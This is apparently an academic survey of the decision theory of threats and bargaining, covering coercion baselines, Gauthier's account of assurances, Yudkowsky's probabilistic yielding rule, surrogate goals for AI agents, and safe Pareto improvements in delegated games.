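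Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls accounts of this kind "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. Two other tests concern the threatener. The first is whether he would do the harm if it had no effect on the target's choices, and the second is whether doing it would make him worse off.

Three cases show how far the tests agree:

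- A blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each side.
- A state demands $5,000 in tax and jails people who don't pay. Jailing one person costs it $40,000, but if it let her off, it would lose more than that because others would stop paying.
- A seller asks $9,000 for a car that is worth $6,000 to him and $10,000 to the buyer. She offers $7,000, and he walks away.

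| Is the consequence of refusing... | Blackmail letter | Tax demand | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| worse than what would have happened anyway? | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| worse than what she is owed? | Threat, if she is owed silence | Not a threat, if the tax is just | Offer |
| something he would do only for its effect on her? | Threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| costly to the person who carries it out? | Threat | Not a threat | Threat |

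The test of what would have happened anyway gives different answers depending on the starting point. By the time the target in mechanical blackmail reads her letter, the program is already running and will publish the secret unless she pays. Measured from that moment, the chance to stop it is an offer. To count it as a threat, she has to measure from before the blackmailer started the program. The philosopher David Zimmerman makes a similar correction in the case of an employer who offers a starving islander a pittance while preventing her from building a boat. He compares the offer with what she could have had without the employer's interference.

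The test also fails if "anyway" just means "as before". The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a worse offer. With tax, the result depends largely on what we imagine removing. Without the demand, the taxpayer would stay out of prison and keep her $5,000, but without the state she would also have no courts or roads.

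In *Coercion*, the standard work on the subject, Alan Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that her rights would be violated. By this test a just tax is not a threat, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such accounts have difficulty describing law enforcement as justified coercion. The test is harder to apply to blackmail, since someone with an incriminating secret may have no right to have it kept. People also disagree about what they owe one another. One of Nesov's readers points out that when firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

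The moral test can also lead to bad policies. The slave owner is to blame, as the test implies, but if he would have beaten the slave anyway, whatever the slave's policy was, refusing the task only gets the slave beaten.

Another reader suggests that an action is a threat if the other party wouldn't take it when he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. The blackmailer would then keep quiet, since publishing would ruin him too, so he is making a threat. The state isn't, because it would still jail a taxpayer whom nothing could persuade, in order to keep others paying. The seller would accept $7,000 from a buyer he knew could never pay more, because he would still make $1,000. His walking away is therefore a threat by this test, although most people would call it ordinary haggling.

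The same reader noticed that this test gives people a reason to become sadists, so that their threats look like offers. A man who enjoys blowing up cars would blow yours up anyway, so he is providing a service if he takes $10,000 to refrain. The reader suggested asking whether he would have acquired the taste if he hadn't expected people to pay. But the target may know only the man's demand, and not enough of his history to answer that question.

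Another test counts a proposal as a threat only if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. These are the threats that a policy of refusing is most likely to deter, because the threatener would regret having to carry them out. But the test misses much extortion, in which the extortionist loses little or nothing by following through. It also misses the car bomber who enjoys his work, and the ransomware attacker, who loses nothing by leaving files locked.

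### Gauthier on assurances and threats

Cost to the threatener is central to Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, which argues that a rational agent can be bound by her promises without being bound by her threats. (He says "assurances", to leave out the moral associations of promising.)

Gauthier begins with two farmers. The first needs help with his harvest next week, and the second needs help a week later. The first is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once he has received help, returning it would only make him worse off. The second farmer can tell whether he is sincere, so if he is the sort of person who wouldn't return the help, she doesn't help him and both harvest alone.

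Gauthier proposes judging courses of action as wholes. The farmer can't choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it, because a sincere assurance requires the intention to keep it. When the time comes to act, he should compare keeping his word with how things would have gone if he had never given it. If the help was worth $500 to him and returning the help costs $200, he is $300 better off than if he had harvested alone, so he should keep his word.

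By the same rule, an agent may back out of a commitment if keeping it would leave him worse off than never having made it. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting an important job interview, can rationally break the promise because he would have done better to promise nothing. But someone who offers $100 for an object he could have had for $50 should still pay if the object is worth more than $100 to him, since he is better off than with no deal.

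Now suppose the farmers share a lane, which the second has stopped helping to maintain because she knows the first needs it anyway. He could threaten to let it fall into ruin. The lane is worth $1,000 a year to him, and maintaining it alone costs him $600. If she ignores the threat and he carries it out, he gets nothing from the lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained it alone and been $400 better off. By Gauthier's rule, he shouldn't carry out the threat, and since he knows this beforehand, he can't sincerely make it.

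The two cases differ in what the agent knows when he has to act. A farmer who has to keep his assurance knows that it worked, because he has received the help he wanted, while one who has to carry out his threat knows that it failed.

In 1984, Gauthier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to issue a threat given the odds, it was also rational to carry it out, provided the threatener had foreseen the situation he was now in. By 1994, he thought he had overlooked what the threatener learns when the threat fails, which is that making it was not to his advantage.

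The new rule has a drawback, which he illustrates with a risky assurance. Going without help is worth 5 to him. Exchanging help is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, or 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise to return his neighbour's help. But in the unlucky case he would end up with 0 instead of 5, so under his rule he would break his word. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so helping him is worth 8 to her on average. She can get 9 without him, so she declines.

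Gauthier reduces this disadvantage by letting agents commit to policies. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money by retaliating on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. On his account, it can then rationally retaliate on that occasion too. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where a single failure would lose the agent more than the whole policy could ever gain.

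In the earlier cases, the rule gives a combination of answers that no theory choosing policies by the prior would give. The hitchhiker pays her driver, because she is better off than if she had given no assurance. After heads, the agent in counterfactual mugging refuses Omega, because a policy of paying has cost her $100 and gained her nothing. A target who receives the letter by mistake in mechanical blackmail should refuse only if her policy of refusing has saved, or will save, more than it is about to cost her. If the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, she should refuse only if, without that policy, she would have paid more than a thousand such demands.

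Critics have attacked the rule from both sides. Parfit (2001) takes the same view of useful dispositions as in his story of the two islanders. Against Gauthier's early position, he points out that a disposition to carry out threats, or to ignore them, can serve our interests as trustworthiness can. MacIntosh argues that neither version of Gauthier's theory really departs from the standard view, and that the correct theory would count both keeping assurances and carrying out threats as rational. UDT also treats the two alike, because it evaluates both by the prior.

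Gauthier suggests that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, because it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting them. The game between the baron and the countess gives a reason to doubt this, since each side could hope that the other would adapt.

### Whether payoffs are enough

Nesov doubts that "blackmail" names any property of a decision problem. He hypothesizes that we call a situation blackmail when we judge, by some mental process we don't understand, that we shouldn't cooperate. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" is less useful than it sounds, because an agent must first sort threats from trades, which is the difficult part.

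He questions the baseline itself. A target reading a blackmail letter knows that the blackmailer didn't leave her alone, so he asks why she should compare her options with that unreal situation rather than one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster (a joke deity) gives her $1,000. A reader replies that the blackmailer might have left her alone if she had convincingly committed to refusing, but no commitment could bring the monster into existence. Nesov agrees that the difference is intuitively obvious but asks what makes it so. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. If the blackmailer's choice followed from his code, then the situation in which he makes no threat is logically impossible, and the baseline depends on what she would have had in it.

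One reader tried to define blackmail using only the two sides' payoffs. On this definition, someone making an offer proposes to do something that he would rather not do but the other party wants, such as handing over his car, while a blackmailer proposes to do something that neither of them wants. This distinguishes the car dealer from the blackmailer without a baseline, so Nesov's doubt is too strong if it covers the proposer's payoffs as well as the target's. But another reader pointed out that the definition makes punishing criminals a form of blackmail. Someone who replied doubted that this was a problem, but suggested reserving the word "blackmail" for threats that social conventions don't legitimise, which brings back the moral test.

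A more promising reply starts from the fact that the target wants a trader to choose her but wants a threatener to choose someone else. Giving in to blackmail encourages people to dig up secrets, while buying goods encourages people to stock them. Nesov later similarly guessed that you are being blackmailed when you wish the situation weren't happening and the right response is whatever makes it least probable. A reader objected that this also describes the blackmailer, who doesn't want to be refused and commits to a ruinous response to make refusal less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer could still have chosen not to threaten anyone, but the reader didn't find the distinction clear.

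If this reply is right, an agent who chooses policies doesn't need to classify a proposal before deciding how to respond. She compares the results of a policy of accepting such proposals with the results of a policy of refusing them, and "threat" is a convenient name for the proposals she does better to refuse. But she can make this comparison only if she knows how other people would respond to each policy. Otherwise she still has to rely on rough signs, such as whether the other party seems to be going out of his way to hurt her.

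### What a wrong label costs

Suppose that a target can't tell threats from trades, and that a share t of the proposals that might come her way are threats. Accepting a trade gains her g. Threateners demand d. If she refuses everything, most of them leave her alone, but a fraction e threaten her anyway and do damage D. Accepting everything gains her (1 − t)g − td on average, and refusing everything costs her teD. Refusing is better if

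t(d − eD) > (1 − t)g

Suppose the demand is $1,000, the damage is $10,000, the error rate is 5% and she gains $500 from each trade. She should then refuse if more than half of the proposals are threats. If the error rate is 10% or more, refusing is never better, even if every proposal is a threat.

These figures leave out attempts to exploit her uncertainty. An extortionist can claim that someone else plans to hurt her, and offer to prevent it if she covers his expenses. If she accepts every proposal that sounds like a service, threateners will learn to describe their threats this way. If she refuses them all, she will also turn away real bodyguards, who will work for someone else.

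Courts face a version of this problem when they decide whether to excuse people who did something harmful under threat. A lenient rule makes giving in more reasonable and so makes coercion more profitable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A strict rule deters some coercers but punishes people who give in to the others. Courts don't have this difficulty with someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm, because leniency doesn't make storms more likely.

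Even a correct label doesn't settle what to do. By the test of what would have happened anyway, the tax demand is a threat, but a taxpayer who therefore refuses goes to prison. The state is close to being a fixed threatener, since it jails people who evade tax whatever their policy is. (Another approach, taken up in the next section, is to ask whether a demand is fair instead of whether it is a threat.)

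She may not want to deter the state anyway. Suppose that everyone's $5,000 pays for services worth $8,000 to each person, and that without a penalty most people would stop paying and the services would collapse. She gains $3,000 from an arrangement that depends on threatening everybody, including her. The farmer who threatens to abandon the shared lane is trying to enforce a similar arrangement, but he has no court to help him.

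## Ultimatums and Chicken: yielding with a chosen probability, and decoy goals

An agent who can't tell whether a demand is a threat may still have a view about whether it is fair. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that uses this view to decide how often to give in. The agent accepts every fair demand, and accepts an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the other side earns less, on average, than it would by making a fair demand.

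### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. If the proposer knows that she accepts any positive sum, he offers her $1. If he knows that she rejects anything below $5, he offers her $5, but this policy leaves her with nothing if a proposer offers $4.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below $5 divided by the amount the proposer would keep. If he would keep $9, she accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

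| Proposer keeps | Limit on acceptance | She accepts | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | none | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | 82% | $4.92 | $3.28 |
| $7 | 71.4% | 70% | $4.90 | $2.10 |
| $8 | 62.5% | 61% | $4.88 | $1.22 |
| $9 | 55.6% | 54% | $4.86 | $0.54 |

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer does best by offering an even split, and the responder still gets something from people who don't. One reader suggested the simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. An even split is again the proposer's best offer, but the responder rejects it half the time. Yudkowsky's rule has her accept as often as she can without making it profitable to offer her less than half.

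### Chicken and blackmail

The same reasoning works when a refusal does damage. Let G be what the other side gets if the agent gives in, L what he gets if she refuses, and F what he would get from a fair arrangement. She should give in with a probability p such that

p < (F − L) / (G − L)

In one game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, so F is 2. If one driver has committed to going straight, the limit on the other's probability of swerving is 102/105, or about 97.1%. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given him.

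Against a driver who has already committed, she averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving but better than the −100 she would get by never swerving. Her rule benefits her only through the drivers who see that they wouldn't gain by committing and agree to the coin toss. Suppose these drivers would commit if she always swerved, while a share r of drivers commit whatever she does. Her rule then beats always swerving if r is below about 50%. Never swerving beats her rule only if r is below about 3%.

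In blackmail, the fair arrangement is for the threatener to leave the target alone and gain nothing. If he demands d and would lose c by carrying out the threat, the limit on the target's probability of paying becomes c/(c + d). This is 60% in counterfactual blackmail and 99.9% in mechanical blackmail, the same rates above which those threats are profitable.

The second figure greatly improves the target's position. Suppose she pays the $1,000 in mechanical blackmail 99.8% of the time. A threatener then loses $1,002 on average, so a responsive one leaves her alone. Each threat from a fixed threatener costs her $2,998 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refused. Always paying beats this policy only if more than a third of threateners are fixed, while it beats always refusing if more than 0.1% are.

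The improvement disappears when carrying out a threat costs nothing, as with ransomware, because any noticeable chance of payment then makes an attack worthwhile.

The formula also leaves out the agent's own loss from refusing. If she lost 10,000 in a crash instead of 100, she would still refuse 3% of the time under this rule, and her average payoff would be about −301.

### What the other side has to foresee

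The threatener must be able to estimate the target's probability of paying quite precisely. In mechanical blackmail, someone who thinks she pays 99.95% of the time expects to make about $500 from a threat. If she really pays 99.8% of the time, his error of 0.15 percentage points is enough to make him threaten her, and he probably gets his money. She can allow for such errors by refusing more often. If she pays 99% of the time, each threat loses the threatener an average of $9,010, but it costs her an average of $10,990.

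He must also be unable to predict the outcome of her random choice. If he knows how the die will land, he can choose to threaten her only when the roll means she will pay. This matters for the perfect predictors in the earlier cases. A researcher who can run a program's code can predict any random numbers that the code itself generates, so the program needs a source of randomness that he can't predict.

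The calculation also requires her to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If she knows nothing about this, defenders of the rule advise her to refuse outright, or to give in so rarely that no plausible threatener could profit.

### The rock with "$9" painted on it

Suppose the proposer is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The responder can accept the remaining $1 or get nothing. Under the rule, she accepts 54% of the time and averages $0.54. She would do better to accept every time and get $1, because her refusals can't change what is painted on the rock.

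Defenders say that she should treat the rock like any other proposer, because otherwise people will paint more rocks. This is a good reply if somebody painted the rock to collect the $9. But refusing to swerve 3% of the time won't make natural boulders roll towards her car less often, and defenders agree that she should swerve for those. They think she should still apply the rule to a boulder that somebody pushed, and to a person who made himself as rigid as a boulder because he expected drivers to give way.

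She then has to find out where the demand came from, and people who want her to give in have a reason to hide this. One reader observed that companies already do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to negotiate. Another replied that the responder is still dealing with the company, whoever delivers its message.

If she can't tell the cases apart, the best policy again depends on how many opponents she can't influence. In Slepnev's number game, insisting on an even split was worse than always accepting if more than 80% of humans were fixed on 9, or more than 20% on 6. Accepting with the probabilities in the table raised these limits to about 90% and 58%.

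A threatener can also commit himself to ignoring her probabilities, expecting her to see that refusing him is pointless. This is the symmetry between the baron and the countess again, and randomising doesn't remove it, though it does make a clash much less likely. One reader recalled that Yudkowsky had called it an open problem whether the rule could be derived from a formal version of the theories.

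### Two ideas of what is fair

Yudkowsky explains the rule in a story about children who divide twelve sweets. A child who asks for seven may have made an honest mistake, especially if the two did different amounts of work for them. The other child therefore accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, and both understand that a rejection isn't a punishment. Neither can gain by pretending to have a different idea of fairness.

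The rule would have helped Kokotajlo's two machines, which went to war over rival standards of fairness. In the earlier $100 million example, one party thought it should get $66.7 million and the other wanted an even split. If the first party proposes its own split, the second accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, because it thinks $50 million would be fair for the first. If the second proposes an even split, the first accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, because it thinks $33.3 million would be fair for the second. On average, this still wastes between a quarter and a third of the money, whereas flat refusal would waste all of it.

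Both sides therefore lose when they honestly disagree about what is fair, and it is unclear whether they should revise their standards after repeated rejections. If the responder moves towards the proposer's standard, he can profit by holding out, but if she never moves, both keep losing. One critic warned that if people never revise their standards, the rule could be almost as destructive in complicated negotiations as never giving in. A defender answered that children who play together can learn from each other what is fair, but that strangers shouldn't adjust their standards, least of all towards an unequal one.

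### Giving the threatener something else to threaten

Another proposal keeps the same chance of giving in but makes refusal less destructive. The target adopts a surrogate goal, something harmless that she comes to care about so that people threaten it instead of what she really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls the new goal a "honeypot". It could be as pointless as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact diameter.

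*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Bob lets an AI agent handle his business dealings. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore has his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can now threaten to burn the money instead.

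Suppose that leaving the market would move $200 from Bob to Alice, that the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage, and that the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | $140 | $140 |
| Bob's average loss | $360 | $160 |

Alice is as likely to get her way as before, and a refusal still costs her $100. Bob still loses $160 on average from the times his agent gives in, but he no longer suffers the damage when it refuses. He also doesn't have to decide whether Alice deserves anything, which he would have to do if he offered her a settlement.

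Several conditions have to hold for neither side to lose:

- The agent must give in equally often to both threats, and Alice must believe that it will.
- The decoy must cost Alice as much to carry out as the original threat. If burning $10 were enough, she would have more reason to make threats.
- The decoy must be harmless to Bob, and the agent mustn't waste his money protecting it when nobody is making a threat.
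- Alice must actually choose the decoy. If both threats work equally well, she has no reason to prefer it.

Bob could meet the last condition by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But if Alice then overlooked the decoy, his agent would refuse her more often, so he would suffer the damage more often.

The costs are also hard to match. Baumann's 2018 paper *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a threatener may have private information about what carrying out a threat would cost her. For example, if Alice can get $100 worth of advertising for $60, she will prefer to threaten to advertise.

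Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat threats to burn money the same way as ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a matching threat of each kind. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better. So did having the model detect a threat to burn money, translate the threat into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation in a separate conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. This translation method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

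The results show that a model can treat both threats alike and, with the translation method, act almost as usual when money might burn but nobody is making a threat. However, the experiments included no threatener who had to decide whether to trust the agent and switch to the decoy. The training took place in April 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared.

### Replacing a war without changing the bargaining

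Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines for people who let representatives bargain for them. A change in the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if everybody is certain to do at least as well as they would have without it, so nobody needs to estimate how the bargaining would have gone.

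In the main example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, each commission chooses between sending an army to claim the desert and using its army only for defence. The countries could instead forbid armies and let the commissions choose whether to send an unarmed leader to claim it. The first payoff in each pair is the first country's.

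| | With armies | Without armies | How the commissions must value the unarmed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions must treat a clash between unarmed leaders as though it were a war. They then face the same game as before under different names, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, their countries now get 1 each instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. Whatever the chance of war, the change leaves neither country worse off.

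Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an act that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such acts doesn't affect how representatives play. They also assume that representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the acts and the scale of each player's payoffs.

Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed opponent. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs can do this in equilibrium by reading each other, if the default gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The commissions must also be unable to act on their countries' true payoffs, because under those payoffs, demanding the desert without an army is always better than not demanding it. A country that demands it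 gets 1 instead of 0 if the other side does too, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side doesn't.

### Why this doesn't settle who yields

A country that would have backed down when facing an army now backs down when facing an unarmed leader, and it still gets nothing. A safe improvement has to leave such outcomes unchanged when any help for the loser would hurt the winner.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a game like Chicken, in which a player who is aggressive while the other yields gets 4, and the one who yields gets 0. The players could instead agree on an outcome worth 3 to each. If each is equally likely to be the one who yields and they never clash, each averages 2 without the agreement, so it would help both on average. But it isn't safe, because whoever would have won gets 3 instead of 4, so neither player will agree if both expect to win.

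*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to players who do have beliefs about each other. Each player submits a program that first computes the result of both sides bargaining as usual. If that result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement on it, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep the original result.

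In one example, two people, A and B, must agree on a time to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each insists on their favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. Programs that can renegotiate could move them to the third slot instead. Each person can still hold out for 3, so being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken their position.

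DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to be unwilling to renegotiate if they are sure that nobody will punish them for being willing. Under similar assumptions, each player can expect at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each person, and nobody is guaranteed more.

The floor gives a target of blackmail less protection. In counterfactual blackmail, the outcomes that waste nothing include the one in which she pays $100 million, so her floor is a loss of $100 million. That is better than losing $150 million when the virus activates, but no better than giving in.

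The players must also agree on which improvement to use. Suppose the countries in the desert example could replace war with either of two peaceful settlements, each favouring a different country. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever settlement the other side demands, since either is better than war. But if both countries insist on the one that favours them, they face the same kind of bargaining problem they had over the desert.

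### Payments, outside bets and new results

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players pay each other as part of the agreement. In one version of Chicken, each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both have bound themselves to act and pay according to what they wrote.

| What they write | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
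|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff under the agreement is half the ordinary one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is better in any situation, so the drivers have no reason to play differently. The gains come from one driver's extra option to concede outright. The other driver then gets 8 and she gets 0, so she would never concede this way without being paid. Under the agreement, she does so when she has written "swerve" and he has written "dare", and he pays her 3. He ends up with 5 and she ends up with 3, so he still does better, but she loses less by yielding than she would without the agreement.

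An outsider can provide the gains when the game has no such option. Suppose that every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total, while a crash is worth −18, or −9 to each driver. The drivers agree that if both write "dare", they will choose an outcome worth 6 and give 24 to whoever holds a certain contract. Each still ends up with −9, so their reasons for daring or swerving don't change. They sell the contract before the game. If each dares one time in six, the contract pays out once in 36 games on average, so it is worth 2/3, and each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens. The sale mustn't affect how they play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price until after the game.

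They also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Their methods found safe improvements far more often than earlier methods, especially when players could pay each other. However, payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can argue over how to divide the gains.

Two papers from 2025 address other limits of the original setting. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* considers an outsider, such as a friend of both players, who must choose which game they will play without knowing how they would play either.

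Making a clash harmless to both sides can conflict with Yudkowsky's rule. In the first game of Chicken above, refusing 3% of the time was enough to deter a committed driver because he lost 100 in each crash. If an agreement replaced the crash with an outcome worth 0, the same refusal rate would leave him averaging 4.85, well above the fair value of 2. To deter him, the other driver would have to swerve less than 40% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having representatives bargain as though the crash were still real, but whoever appoints a representative knows that it isn't and has a reason to pick a reckless one. A surrogate goal that protects only the target doesn't create this problem, since carrying out the threat still hurts the threatener as much as before.
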